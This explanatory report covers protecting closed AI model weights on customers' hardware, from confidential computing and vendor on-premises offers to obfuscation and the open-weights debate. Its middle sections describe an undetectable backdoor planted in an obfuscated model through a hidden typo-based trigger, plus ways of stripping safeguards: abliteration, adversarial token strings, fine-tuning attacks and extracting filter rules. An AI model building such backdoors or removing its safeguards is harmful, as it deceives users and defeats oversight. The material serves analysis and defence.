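The most complete repair is memory that resists tampering and replay. To detect replayed data, a processor can keep a counter for each block of memory and increase it at every write. If it also uses the counter in the encryption, the same data produces different ciphertext each time, which removes the repetition that TEE.fail relied on. But with an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block, a terabyte of data would need 125 gigabytes of counters, far too much to store inside the processor. The counters must therefore go in ordinary memory, where they too need protection, and checking them slows down access.

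Chuang and colleagues call for research into doing this at server scale, and report that Intel cannot add it to existing processors through an update. But a developer may not need it for the whole machine, because most of a running model is in GPU memory. A small, strongly protected area might be enough to hold the attestation keys and decrypt the weights a piece at a time. That would require a new hardware design. Existing software would also need changes, because TDX protects entire virtual machines.

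*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the silicon for the back of its chips. This could make it harder to probe the circuits directly. But an interposer sits outside the processor, so shielding the silicon alone wouldn't stop it.

A tamper-responding enclosure would cover the parts that an interposer needs to reach. Banks already keep some payment keys in small modules that erase the keys when sensors detect someone cutting into the case. An AI server is harder to protect this way. Eight powerful GPUs can give off around ten kilowatts of heat, so the enclosure needs openings for air or coolant, and staff have to be able to replace broken parts. The sensors must also keep working when someone unplugs the server. A false alarm would leave a hospital without its model until the developer sent a new key. Enclosing only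 the main processors and their memory modules may be more practical, since the interposer attacks all pass through those.

Cameras and inspections are cheaper, but a three-minute attack leaves little time to react. A monthly inspection would miss an interposer installed and removed between visits. Continuous video could catch the installation if the developer received the recording directly and somebody watched it. Seals on the memory slots would at least show that someone had opened them. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn of devices planted during delivery, so the developer should inspect the server before sealing it.

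Location checks don't protect against an owner who can open the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects now verify that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, and that some are starting to accept only listed processors. A list would stop an outsider from using a key extracted from a server elsewhere, but it has to include the hospital's own processor, which the hospital can open. The check works when the developer trusts the people at the location, and that trust is in doubt here.

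CloakLM is designed to make data stolen from GPU memory hard to interpret. Software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly stretches of that memory. CloakLM scatters them in two-megabyte pages, periodically reshuffles the pages, and fills the spare capacity of the connection to the host to slow copying. In tests on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, it slowed normal use negligibly. A reconstruction attack that had worked on 11 gigabytes could not reconstruct 64 megabytes under CloakLM within eight hours.

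That attack tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known answer. With 64 megabytes there are 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, so guessing predictably failed. But each page still contains real weights. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker might match the pages to the public model instead of guessing their order, as others have done with disguised weights. Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder. They also assume a trusted host, because anyone who controls it can look up where each page belongs. CloakLM could therefore help against another tenant in a shared data centre, but not against a hospital that runs the host itself.

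Some researchers want to build usage rules into AI chips. A separate security processor next to the GPU could check a licence, count answers or keep a reliable clock, which would solve several of the problems with expiry dates and query limits. It would be most useful for enforcing conditions that today's confidential GPUs leave to software. The owner could still physically attack the processor, so it would need its own tamper-resistant packaging.

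### A partner, a state and an anonymous buyer

Confidential hardware is worth having when the owner is a contracted partner with a well-guarded data centre. If the firmware is up to date and the processors are on an approved list, a thief will usually need unobserved access to the memory slots. The developer can have the slots sealed and filmed, and require two people to be present for repairs. A dishonest technician might still succeed, but the partner would risk losing its contract and reputation. These precautions are easier to maintain at three data centres than at 500 hospitals, many of which keep their servers in a locked cupboard.

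A hostile state can order the data centre's owner to give it physical access and the staff to keep quiet. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such compelled access among the ways to install an interposer. A state can also buy spare servers to practise on and pay for laboratory attacks on the GPU itself. A developer should therefore assume that a determined state can obtain any weights stored on its territory, and use hardware protection mainly to delay it. This also applies to the ministry with classified files, because a friendly government may become hostile while it still has the server.

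An anonymous buyer may not have suitable hardware, since Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, according to Unmitigated Risk. Even if every buyer did, the developer would have to accept thousands of unknown processors and rely on none of their owners spending $159 on parts and a few weeks breaking the protection. One success could make the weights public, and a developer unwilling to accept that should not sell the model this way on today's hardware.

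## How are closed models placed on customers' premises and devices today?

Companies that install strong closed models on-site sell them to known customers, such as banks, energy companies and governments, and the seller or a chosen partner usually keeps running the machines. The models that the general public gets inside phones and browsers are much smaller and much less protected. Some developers have also given business partners unencrypted weights and relied on a contract to protect them.

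### AWS AI Factories

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, introduced AI Factories in December 2025. The customer provides a data centre with power and cooling, and AWS installs and operates its own Trainium chips or NVIDIA GPUs, along with storage and networking. On 2 December 2026, Amazon announced that these sites could run Anthropic's Claude, which had not previously been available on customers' premises (Amazon, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership*). AWS also lists OpenAI's models on its product page.

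Customers reach the models through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS's cloud customers already use to call models from several developers. In a hospital, for example, a doctor's question would go to a machine room on site, and the answer would come back without leaving the building.

Few hospitals could take up the offer alone. KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German trade article, notes that the offer suits only organisations with room for a GPU cluster. But several organisations may share one site, so a regional health authority could perhaps run one for all its hospitals. AWS estimates in its FAQ that installation takes three to six months once the customer hands over a finished data centre. A customer who handed one over on the day of the announcement would get a working system between March and June 2027.

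Reports differ on whether anyone runs Claude this way yet. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the Turkish bank Akbank is using it for customer support and risk management, but Amazon lists Akbank only among organisations "looking to bring" Claude on-premises. Amazon's version is probably accurate, since the company has every reason to advertise a working customer.

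### What keeps the customer away from the weights?

Only AWS staff may operate the infrastructure and the services on it. A hospital's programmers can run their own software on virtual machines there, but they reach Claude through the Bedrock API. They can query the model just as a cloud customer can, but the hospital can also physically reach the machine.

AWS's main technical claim is that its staff and systems cannot log in to a server running on Nitro, its custom hardware and firmware, or read the memory of the server's virtual machines. The newest version, Nitro v7, applies this restriction to Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs under the name Zero Operator Access.

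This is a promise to customers about their own data. The aims AWS set out for Nitro in 2024 do mention weights, saying that the infrastructure operator must be unable to reach AI data "such as AI model weights" (AWSInsider, 2024). But the operator there is AWS, and when Claude runs in a bank's data centre, Anthropic also needs to keep out the bank. Another aim comes closer, because it would let customers isolate AI data from themselves. However, that protection is optional for the customer, and Anthropic needs one that the customer can't switch off.

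AWS says on its product page that "no one, including AWS" can access the customer's workloads. Taken literally, that excludes the bank's technicians too. But AWS doesn't explain, there or in the FAQ, how it protects a developer's weights from the owner of the building. KIberblick reviewed the AWS and Anthropic announcements and found no information about the weights either. OpenAI (2026) announced expanded work with AWS a day before the Claude launch. The announcement's opening summary covers cybersecurity models on Bedrock, credits for customers and engineering support, but not customers' data centres.

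Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". It also says that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic allowed on-premises use, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*. Anthropic's requirements almost certainly include some protection for the model weights, which are its most valuable files. But Amazon's phrase doesn't specify whether they involve sealed racks, keys tied to particular chips or mainly a contract.

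AWS already has components suited to protected deployment. In September 2025, it introduced a way to restrict a decryption key to virtual machines whose software matches an approved measurement (AWS, 2025). On its Compute Blog, AWS describes a design in which one company shares an encrypted model with another, and the recipient runs the model in its own AWS environment without seeing the weights. AWS recommends adding a licensing system that tracks use and can cut off a customer. This design is protected deployment in nearly the sense used here, with AWS as the trusted hardware maker. AWS has not said in its FAQ or on its product page that AI Factories use this design for Claude.

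Outside scrutiny of Nitro is partial. In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) lists a 2023 review of Nitro's security claims by the security firm NCC, and a new component whose isolation of virtual machines AWS has formally verified. KIberblick found no independent check of Zero Operator Access as AWS now offers it, which is consistent with NCC having done its review three years before that launch. The formal proof covers whether one virtual machine can access another, so it doesn't establish what someone could learn by opening the machine's case.

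The interposer attacks on Intel's and AMD's memory protection don't automatically work against Nitro, which AWS designed separately, but they show why physical custody matters. AWS decides who may enter its own data centres, but an AI Factory sits in a room that belongs to the customer or to a company that rents space to the customer. In its FAQ, AWS mentions data-centre assessments and says customers can request rules on the nationality or security clearance of local staff. It doesn't mention locked cages, cameras or seals on the racks.

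### Monitoring, fine-tuning and the off switch

Developers who host a model can watch for misuse, and some customers dislike that. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) relays reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after a change to its data-retention policy. Amazon says that with an AI Factory, model developers have no access to customers' content and nobody uses that content for training.

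Anthropic therefore sees less of how Claude is used. It caught the distillation campaigns against Claude partly by spotting patterns across many accounts and requests. If an Akbank engineer used Claude to produce training data for a rival model, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, though AWS could still count requests or pass on warnings from an automatic filter. In its FAQ, AWS promises the same monitoring and auditing tools as in its cloud, but doesn't say whether anything checks for misuse of the models. The main safeguard against fraud rings is that they are unlikely to build a data centre and complete a joint assessment with AWS.

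Whether customers can fine-tune a model depends on what the operator offers. AWS describes AI Factories as suitable for fine-tuning in general, and customers can train their own models there with AWS's SageMaker service, but neither fact shows whether they can fine-tune Claude or OpenAI's models. In 2024, AWS offered fine-tuning of the older Claude 3 Haiku through its cloud, and customers could use the resulting model without receiving any weights. The same arrangement could work on-premises. However, researchers have used this kind of fine-tuning service to remove a hosted model's safety training, and the developer might not be able to inspect the training examples on a customer's premises.

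The developer can still switch off a closed model running on a customer's premises. Customers manage each AWS AI Factories site through the console of its parent Region, a group of AWS's own data centres, although AWS (2025) advertised "operating independence" at launch. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), prompts and answers stay on the site unless the customer connects it to outside services. New models arrive when AWS releases them in its cloud, and access to Claude Fable depends on the country.

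This arrangement solves problems for the developer that the sealed program could not. AWS can replace a faulty filter, and a customer can't keep the old version by saving a copy of the file. But the customer remains dependent on AWS and Anthropic, which KIberblick compares to bringing a cage into one's own house while the two companies keep the key. If the terms change or a government bans the export, the customer has no say in whether Claude keeps running. Neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run the system without a network, so it doesn't suit the ministry whose computers have no outside connection.

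### Google's and Cohere's versions

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on customers' premises. Since August 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on the air-gapped edition, which never needs a connection to Google or the internet. Singapore's government technology agency was among the early users. The connected edition, which Google manages over the network, is more like AWS's offer.

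Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells Model Vault, which runs a Cohere model for a single customer in a cloud company's data centre rather than on the customer's premises. Since 16 September 2026, the service has used confidential processors and GPUs.

| | AWS AI Factory | Gemini, air-gapped edition | Cohere Model Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the building? | The customer or its landlord | Usually the customer or a local partner | A cloud company |
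| Who runs the machines? | AWS only | Google, a partner or the customer's own operators | Cohere and the cloud company |
| Who might reach the weights? | AWS through its software, or someone who opens a machine | Whoever opens a machine or controls the local keys | Cohere, which owns them |
| Who can read the prompts? | Only the customer, according to Amazon | Nobody outside the site | Only the customer, according to Cohere |
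| Can the customer fine-tune the closed model? | Only through functions AWS offers | Only through functions Google offers | Only through functions Cohere offers |
| Can the developer switch it off remotely? | Yes | No | Yes |

Google's case is the hardest technically. Someone on the site must be able to restart the system after a power cut, so the keys have to be there too. Gemini runs there on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA said in April 2025 that their confidential mode protects users' prompts and fine-tuning data and guards the model's owner against unauthorised access. That promise to the developer is more explicit than the one in AWS's FAQ, but NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from what the technology protects against. If an intelligence agency running its own site opened a server, Google would have no network connection through which to detect it and no way to wipe the key.

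OpenAI accepted a comparable risk before AI Factories existed. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, for scientists whose work includes nuclear security. Guards, clearances and criminal law protect everything at such a site. A developer can reasonably rely on these protections when the customer is its own government, but has less reason to rely on them when the customer is a foreign government.

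Cohere, by contrast, is selling protection for the user's data. Anthropic notes in its work on confidential inference that the same hardware can protect the user's data, the model's weights or both. Cohere's director of serving inference, Manoj Govindassamy, told Kerner that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can see customers' data. Each answer comes with an attestation report that lets the customer check the hardware and software, and Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak prompts. Kerner notes that it isn't clear whether the underlying check happens at every request or only when the machine starts.

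The weights are probably protected too, because an administrator who can't read a prompt in protected memory shouldn't be able to read the weights beside it. Hiding them matters less to Cohere than to Anthropic, since Cohere has published the weights of some of its models, including Command A in 2025, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Cohere charges nothing extra for the confidential version, which is consistent with the low overheads that researchers have measured on well-configured GPUs.

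### Phones, browsers and apps

Only the owner operates a consumer device. Most phones and laptops contain a TEE, but Mao and colleagues note that developers often still store models on these devices in plaintext. Their survey of earlier designs shows why. Slalom, which sends a model's heaviest calculations to an unprotected GPU in masked form, made a small image-recognition network 14 times slower. DarkneTZ saves time by putting only some layers inside the TEE, which leaves the rest unprotected.

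The best-known survey of real apps is now history, but few later studies have matched its breadth. Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. In 41% of those apps the model had no protection, so anyone could unpack the app and copy it. For apps that encrypted their models, the team ran the app and searched its memory for the decrypted version. This worked for 66% of the protected apps they tried. If those were typical, the share of apps that would give up their models comes to

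0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80.

The models were small by today's standards and did jobs such as recognising faces and reading bank cards. But their size makes little difference to the method, because an ordinary encrypted language model also has to be decrypted before it can run.

Outsiders have also obtained the weights of language models built for consumer devices. Google's Chrome browser downloads a small model called Gemini Nano as a file in the user's own folders. In 2024, hobbyists copied the file from test versions of the browser, posted it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and converted it to formats that other software could run. In 2025, Apple gave app developers who agreed to licence terms the files of its on-device model so that they could train adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise the model for one app.

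Safeguards on a device are just as exposed. In July 2025 a programmer used a debugger to read the decryption key from a running program, then published decrypted copies of the filter rules that Apple ships with its on-device models. Anyone could then study which phrases the filters catch and what they miss.

Google and Apple accept these losses because the models aren't worth much to a thief. Google has even released the weights of Gemma 3n, a close relative of Gemini Nano with the same underlying architecture. Both companies keep their largest models on servers. No company has seriously tried to hide one of its best models on consumer devices, so these devices provide no evidence that a valuable model can be kept secret on someone else's machine.

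### When partners get the plain weights

The simplest way to place a closed model with a partner is to send the files under a contract. Meta did something similar in February 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but they had already spread too widely to recall. Meta had approved so many applicants that each had little reason to fear being singled out as the leaker.

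The French company Mistral had far fewer suspects when one of its models leaked in late January 2024. An account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's unreleased models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained starting from Meta's Llama 2.

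The leaked copy was both quantised and watermarked. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly less accurate. This didn't stop users from expanding the weights back into an ordinary format and fine-tuning the result within weeks. The watermark could be useful only after the leak. It may have helped Mistral to recognise its model or trace the customer, but Mensch didn't say whether it had. He suggested that the uploader consider giving Mistral credit, rather than demanding that Hugging Face delete the files.

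Mistral's contract gave it a customer to hold responsible, which a public download would not have done. But the contract couldn't undo the leak, and it bound the customer's company more tightly than the employee who leaked the weights. A developer could give fewer people access and mark each customer's copy differently, which would raise the chance of catching a leaker and might deter others.

In May 2025 Mistral launched Mistral Medium 3, whose weights it did not publish, and offered to let business customers run it on their own hardware. It evidently decided that the risk of a leak was worth taking. That decision is easier to justify for a company whose models are some way behind the frontier. If a competitor can already download a model nearly as good, a leak costs the developer some licence fees. A leak of Claude Opus would also give people access to any capabilities its safeguards had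 blocked.

### What if the operator left?

If Nitro works as AWS describes, a bank with an AI Factory couldn't log in to a host and read Claude's weights from memory, even if AWS's staff left and the bank had all their passwords. This part of the protection is technical and doesn't depend on AWS's staff being there. It would hold against a curious technician.

The bank could then write a program to load the encrypted weights and copy them to a disk, since AWS already lets customers run their own software on virtual machines in an AI Factory. Whether that worked would depend on who controls the key and whether only approved software can use it. AWS sells a tool that restricts keys this way, but hasn't said that Claude's weights depend on it. Today only AWS's staff run Bedrock and the infrastructure beneath it, which probably helps keep the model's files and key away from the bank's programs.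 The bank could also open a server and probe its memory. AWS names no technical barrier to this, so Anthropic is relying on AWS's supervision and on the bank having more to lose from a lawsuit than to gain from the weights.

Filters and limits on fine-tuning would last about as long as the operator controlled the software, since a bank that had extracted the weights could remove both. Extraction is easier to imagine in the other arrangements. Google's air-gapped customers may already run the site without Google's staff, so protecting the weights depends more on the confidential GPUs and the custody of the local keys. Mistral's partner had no operator controlling its access to the weights, and a phone's owner has none either.

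## What do researchers and AI companies say about hiding weights instead of opening them?

Customers who install a closed model on site still depend on the seller, which controls the software and often the keys. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues described a less restrictive arrangement, in which a company obfuscates its model and publishes the file for anyone to run. The main public argument in 2026 was about releasing readable weights, and hidden weights would give each side of that argument only part of what it wants.

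### Letting users pay for the computing

A company that hosts a model pays for the computing behind every answer. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that with a good enough obfuscator, the company could publish the model instead. Users would run it on their own machines and learn nothing more about it than they could through an API. The researchers compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code, which computers can run but people struggle to read. Obfuscation would also stop a rival from reusing part of the network in another product.

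Telling users "nothing that an API wouldn't have told them" is the virtual black box standard, but the team's theorems use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which guarantees less. With today's methods, running an obfuscated model would also cost users far more than hosting costs the company. People have pirated Office for decades, and a buyer could pass on an obfuscated model just as easily, so the plan suits a company that doesn't need to charge for each copy.

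If a hospital trained a model on patient records, obfuscation would hide those records from someone who reads the weights. But Kalavasis and colleagues note that it does nothing against attacks that use only queries, such as testing whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

### A backdoor that nobody can find

The same team's main result is the undetectable backdoor described earlier. In their example, a dishonest consultancy sells a bank an obfuscated loan-approval model with a secret trigger in the least important digits of an application, such as the last digits of a salary. A simple password wouldn't be enough, because anyone who reads the code could find it, and anyone who sees one doctored application could copy its digits into another.

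The consultancy therefore uses a secret seed and a digital signature on the rest of the application. The bank can't find the seed in the obfuscated network, and the network contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. A customer who pays for approval gets digits that work for only one application, so the consultancy can sell each approval separately.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a network trained by any method, if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist. They also assume that honest vendors obfuscate their networks too. Otherwise, an obfuscated network would look suspicious.

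For a language model, the consultancy combines an honest model with a malicious one that stays dormant until a prompt contains the secret seed. Text has no unimportant digits, so the seed has to be hidden in the wording. The team gives an example based on spelling, in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled, which a reader would probably notice. The team assumes that a subtler code exists. The team also leaves out the signature, so someone who captured a working prompt might be able to reuse its hidden seed.

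The proof compares programs of equal size. A second language model could double the file's size, and the bank might ask why, unless honest vendors routinely added that much padding. The consultancy could reduce the size difference by having the malicious and honest models share most of their weights.

### What can the buyer do?

The bank can't find the backdoor by testing, because with a 128-bit seed, a random application would trigger it less than once in 10³⁸ attempts. Studying the file doesn't help either, however long the bank's experts spend on it.

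Buyers of hosted models already have much the same problem with hidden backdoors. Kalavasis and colleagues build on a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how to plant a backdoor in any model so that nobody with only query access can detect it. Obfuscation extends the problem to buyers who have the whole file. Readable weights don't guarantee safety either. Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from people who could read every weight, though only in a few special kinds of network. For ordinary models, readable weights at least give an inspector evidence to examine.

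A buyer could try to disrupt the trigger by adding a little noise to each application, or by having another model correct the typos in each prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest both defences but expect attackers to design triggers that survive them. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and iO is far too slow to use on a real model.

An independent auditor could also inspect the original network before the developer obfuscates it. The auditor would then have to confirm that the obfuscated file came from that network. The developer could share the random numbers its obfuscator used, so the auditor could repeat the process and compare the files. This check is simpler on protected hardware, where the auditor could record a fingerprint of the approved weights for the loading program to check. Either way, the developer has to trust the auditor with the weights, and the buyer has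 to rely on the auditor's skill.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and Mistral, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says that Microsoft coordinated the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they offer mostly closed models. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Anthropic did not sign.

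The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. Customers can use a small, cheap model for routine work and save frontier models for hard problems. They can also adapt a model, keep control of their data and avoid lock-in to one provider. Models distributed with hidden weights would provide some of these benefits.

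| What the signatories want | Obfuscated file | Model on protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data on one's own machines | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid dependence on one provider | Partly: nobody can take the file back, but only the developer can improve it | No, if the developer can withhold the key |
| Adapt the model | Only through functions the developer built in | Only through functions the developer approved |
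| Choose among competing chips | Yes, if they are fast enough | Only among chips the key service accepts |
| Let outsiders look for flaws | By querying it, unless the developer shows them the original | By querying it, unless the developer shows them the original |

On safety, the signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The backdoor theorem supports this warning, since it describes a model whose flaw no outsider could find even with the weights file. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find and repair more weaknesses.

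Many signatories would profit from open weights, including NVIDIA, which sells chips to the people who would run open models. Some also have a commercial interest in closed models. NVIDIA has published an architecture for running proprietary models on customers' hardware, and Mistral offers a closed model for on-premises use.

### What researchers learn from readable weights

Past safety research supports the argument about outside scrutiny. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release plan from a developer of open-weight models, credits open weights with three discoveries about refusals. Researchers found that strings of tokens chosen by an optimisation program can bypass refusals, that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove them, and that they depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer.

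All this work used the models' internal numbers, which perfect obfuscation would hide. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, would be impossible on an obfuscated copy. A developer could still give selected researchers the original, as Thinking Machines proposes for models it has not yet released, but the developer would then decide who gets access and might exclude its harshest critics.

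These discoveries also help people who want to remove safeguards. Suppressing the "refusal direction" became a popular way to do this, known as abliteration. Casper reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that a Hugging Face search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models that people had altered to lack safeguards. Hiding weights would prevent both this kind of alteration and the kind of research that revealed how shallow the safeguards were.

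### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement a few days after the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good when released this way. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

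Amodei disagreed about safety because anyone can remove a released model's guardrails and the weights can't be withdrawn. He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions case by case.

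Scott Alexander found Anthropic's position on open weights ambiguous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he notes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic left readers to work out what should happen then. The criticism is fair, because Amodei says that all sufficiently capable models should be tested before release but doesn't say what a developer should do with a useful open model that fails. The developer could hide the model's weights, though Amodei doesn't mention this option.

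### Could anyone own a hidden model?

Alexander's argument for open weights is that users can't truly own an AI without them. A company lets people use a hosted model only temporarily and under its own rules. If AI becomes central to life, he writes, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

Owning something usually includes being able to keep it and change it. An obfuscated file that needs no permissions would let a hospital keep a model and run it for decades, even if the developer went bankrupt or came to dislike the hospital. But the hospital couldn't repair a fault or remove a rule it disagreed with. With protected hardware, the owner may be able to do neither, because using the model requires a key from someone else. The same is true of any scheme that requires permission for every answer.

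Alexander thinks open weights probably won't last, because a serious hacking or bioterrorism incident would lead governments to ban them. He opposes spending political effort on a ban before then. He also expects other routes to independence from AI companies to be "fewer and harder", but doesn't name any. An obfuscated file might be one such route for people who want a permanent tool and don't need to modify it.

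### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who publishes readable weights can try to ensure that they contain little worth misusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) does this by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. A program flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter drops all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main training set. A less strict version has a second model review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

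The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and then attacked them by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

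Each attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which costs about $100 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A determined group could therefore afford a much larger attack. The group might struggle to find enough suitable text, but nobody knows how much that would hinder it.

Filtering can also be more precise, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse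 it properly.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their program adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The results for a model with about a billion parameters were:

| Method | Medical text the attacker needs |
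|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, and this factor grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original training data. Fine-tuning a model this small on that much text takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern GPU can do in less than a minute.

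This seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted attacks with more than a hundred times as much text, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once the model predicted medical articles well, which may partly reflect learning the articles' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer specific biology questions. After a longer attack, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtered documents, so prediction may recover before usable knowledge does.

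Filtering also works on protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins but not at other tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. An agent that searches the web could find such passages. A technique called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the supplied passage. But combining fine-tuning with a supplied passage defeated every defence the team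 tried.

Hacking may be harder to filter than biology. Thinking Machines observes that dangerous biology depends partly on specific protocols and experimental results, which a model has to read somewhere. A model that understands programming well may be able to work out an attack on its own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. It also cites a study in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

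The alternative is to train a finished model to resist tampering, but this has gone badly. According to Casper and colleagues, when independent teams attack such models, the best defences last several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The paper sets out 16 unsolved problems in five areas:

- **Training data:** how well filtering works for different harms, how to extend it to other languages and larger models, and how abilities emerge from the data.
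- **Training methods:** how to make a model forget durably, how to change its beliefs without side effects, and how to stop it from using harmful information found elsewhere.
- **Tests against tampering:** which benchmarks to use, which modifications show the worst case, how to identify the attacks that matter, and how to test thousands of models.
- **Staged deployment:** how to protect the private part of a divided model, how to make dividing it cheaper, and whether hardware locks or homomorphic encryption are practical.
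- **Tracing:** how to make watermarks survive changes, how to tell which model descends from which, and how to prove how a developer trained one.

Developers report little work on most of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only gpt-oss came with tests against tampering. None of the documentation mentioned staged deployment, tracing or training to resist tampering, though developers may do things they don't document.

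The UK's AI Security Institute set similar priorities in 2025. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, its safeguards researchers gave best-guess ratings to a range of techniques and placed training data curation and audits with full model access among the most important. Some of the institute's staff had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the choice of data curation partly reflects their own research. Full-access audits are difficult to combine with hidden weights unless auditors can see the original weights.

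### Releasing in stages

Thinking Machines wants to widen access gradually, so that defenders can prepare before a model becomes public. It might first offer a monitored API to a limited group, and later to everyone. Customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted researchers could study its weights. The company would publish the weights last, and only if the evidence supported it. It can withdraw access at any stage before that.

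Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling models after testing them with four outside organisations. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, because it doesn't regard refusals as a lasting safeguard once the weights are public. In its tests, even these versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

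Comparing a new model's danger with that of existing models is less reassuring if every developer does it, because each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and point out that the difference is small. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models is not enough on its own and that its approach must change as its models near the frontier. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would stop a release.

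Developers can also use a "split deployment", in which the user runs most of a model's layers and the developer keeps the rest private on a server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions, at least in the small models that researchers have studied. Each new token also requires an exchange with the server, so a ministry with no outside connection couldn't use such a model.

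### Who discusses hidden weights?

The July letter, Amodei's statement, Thinking Machines' plan and the UK AI Security Institute's post don't discuss using obfuscation or protected hardware to keep weights secret. This doesn't show that anyone considered and rejected the idea. Anthropic had co-written a report on running models in protected hardware before Amodei's statement, and its Claude models reached customers' data centres four months after it.

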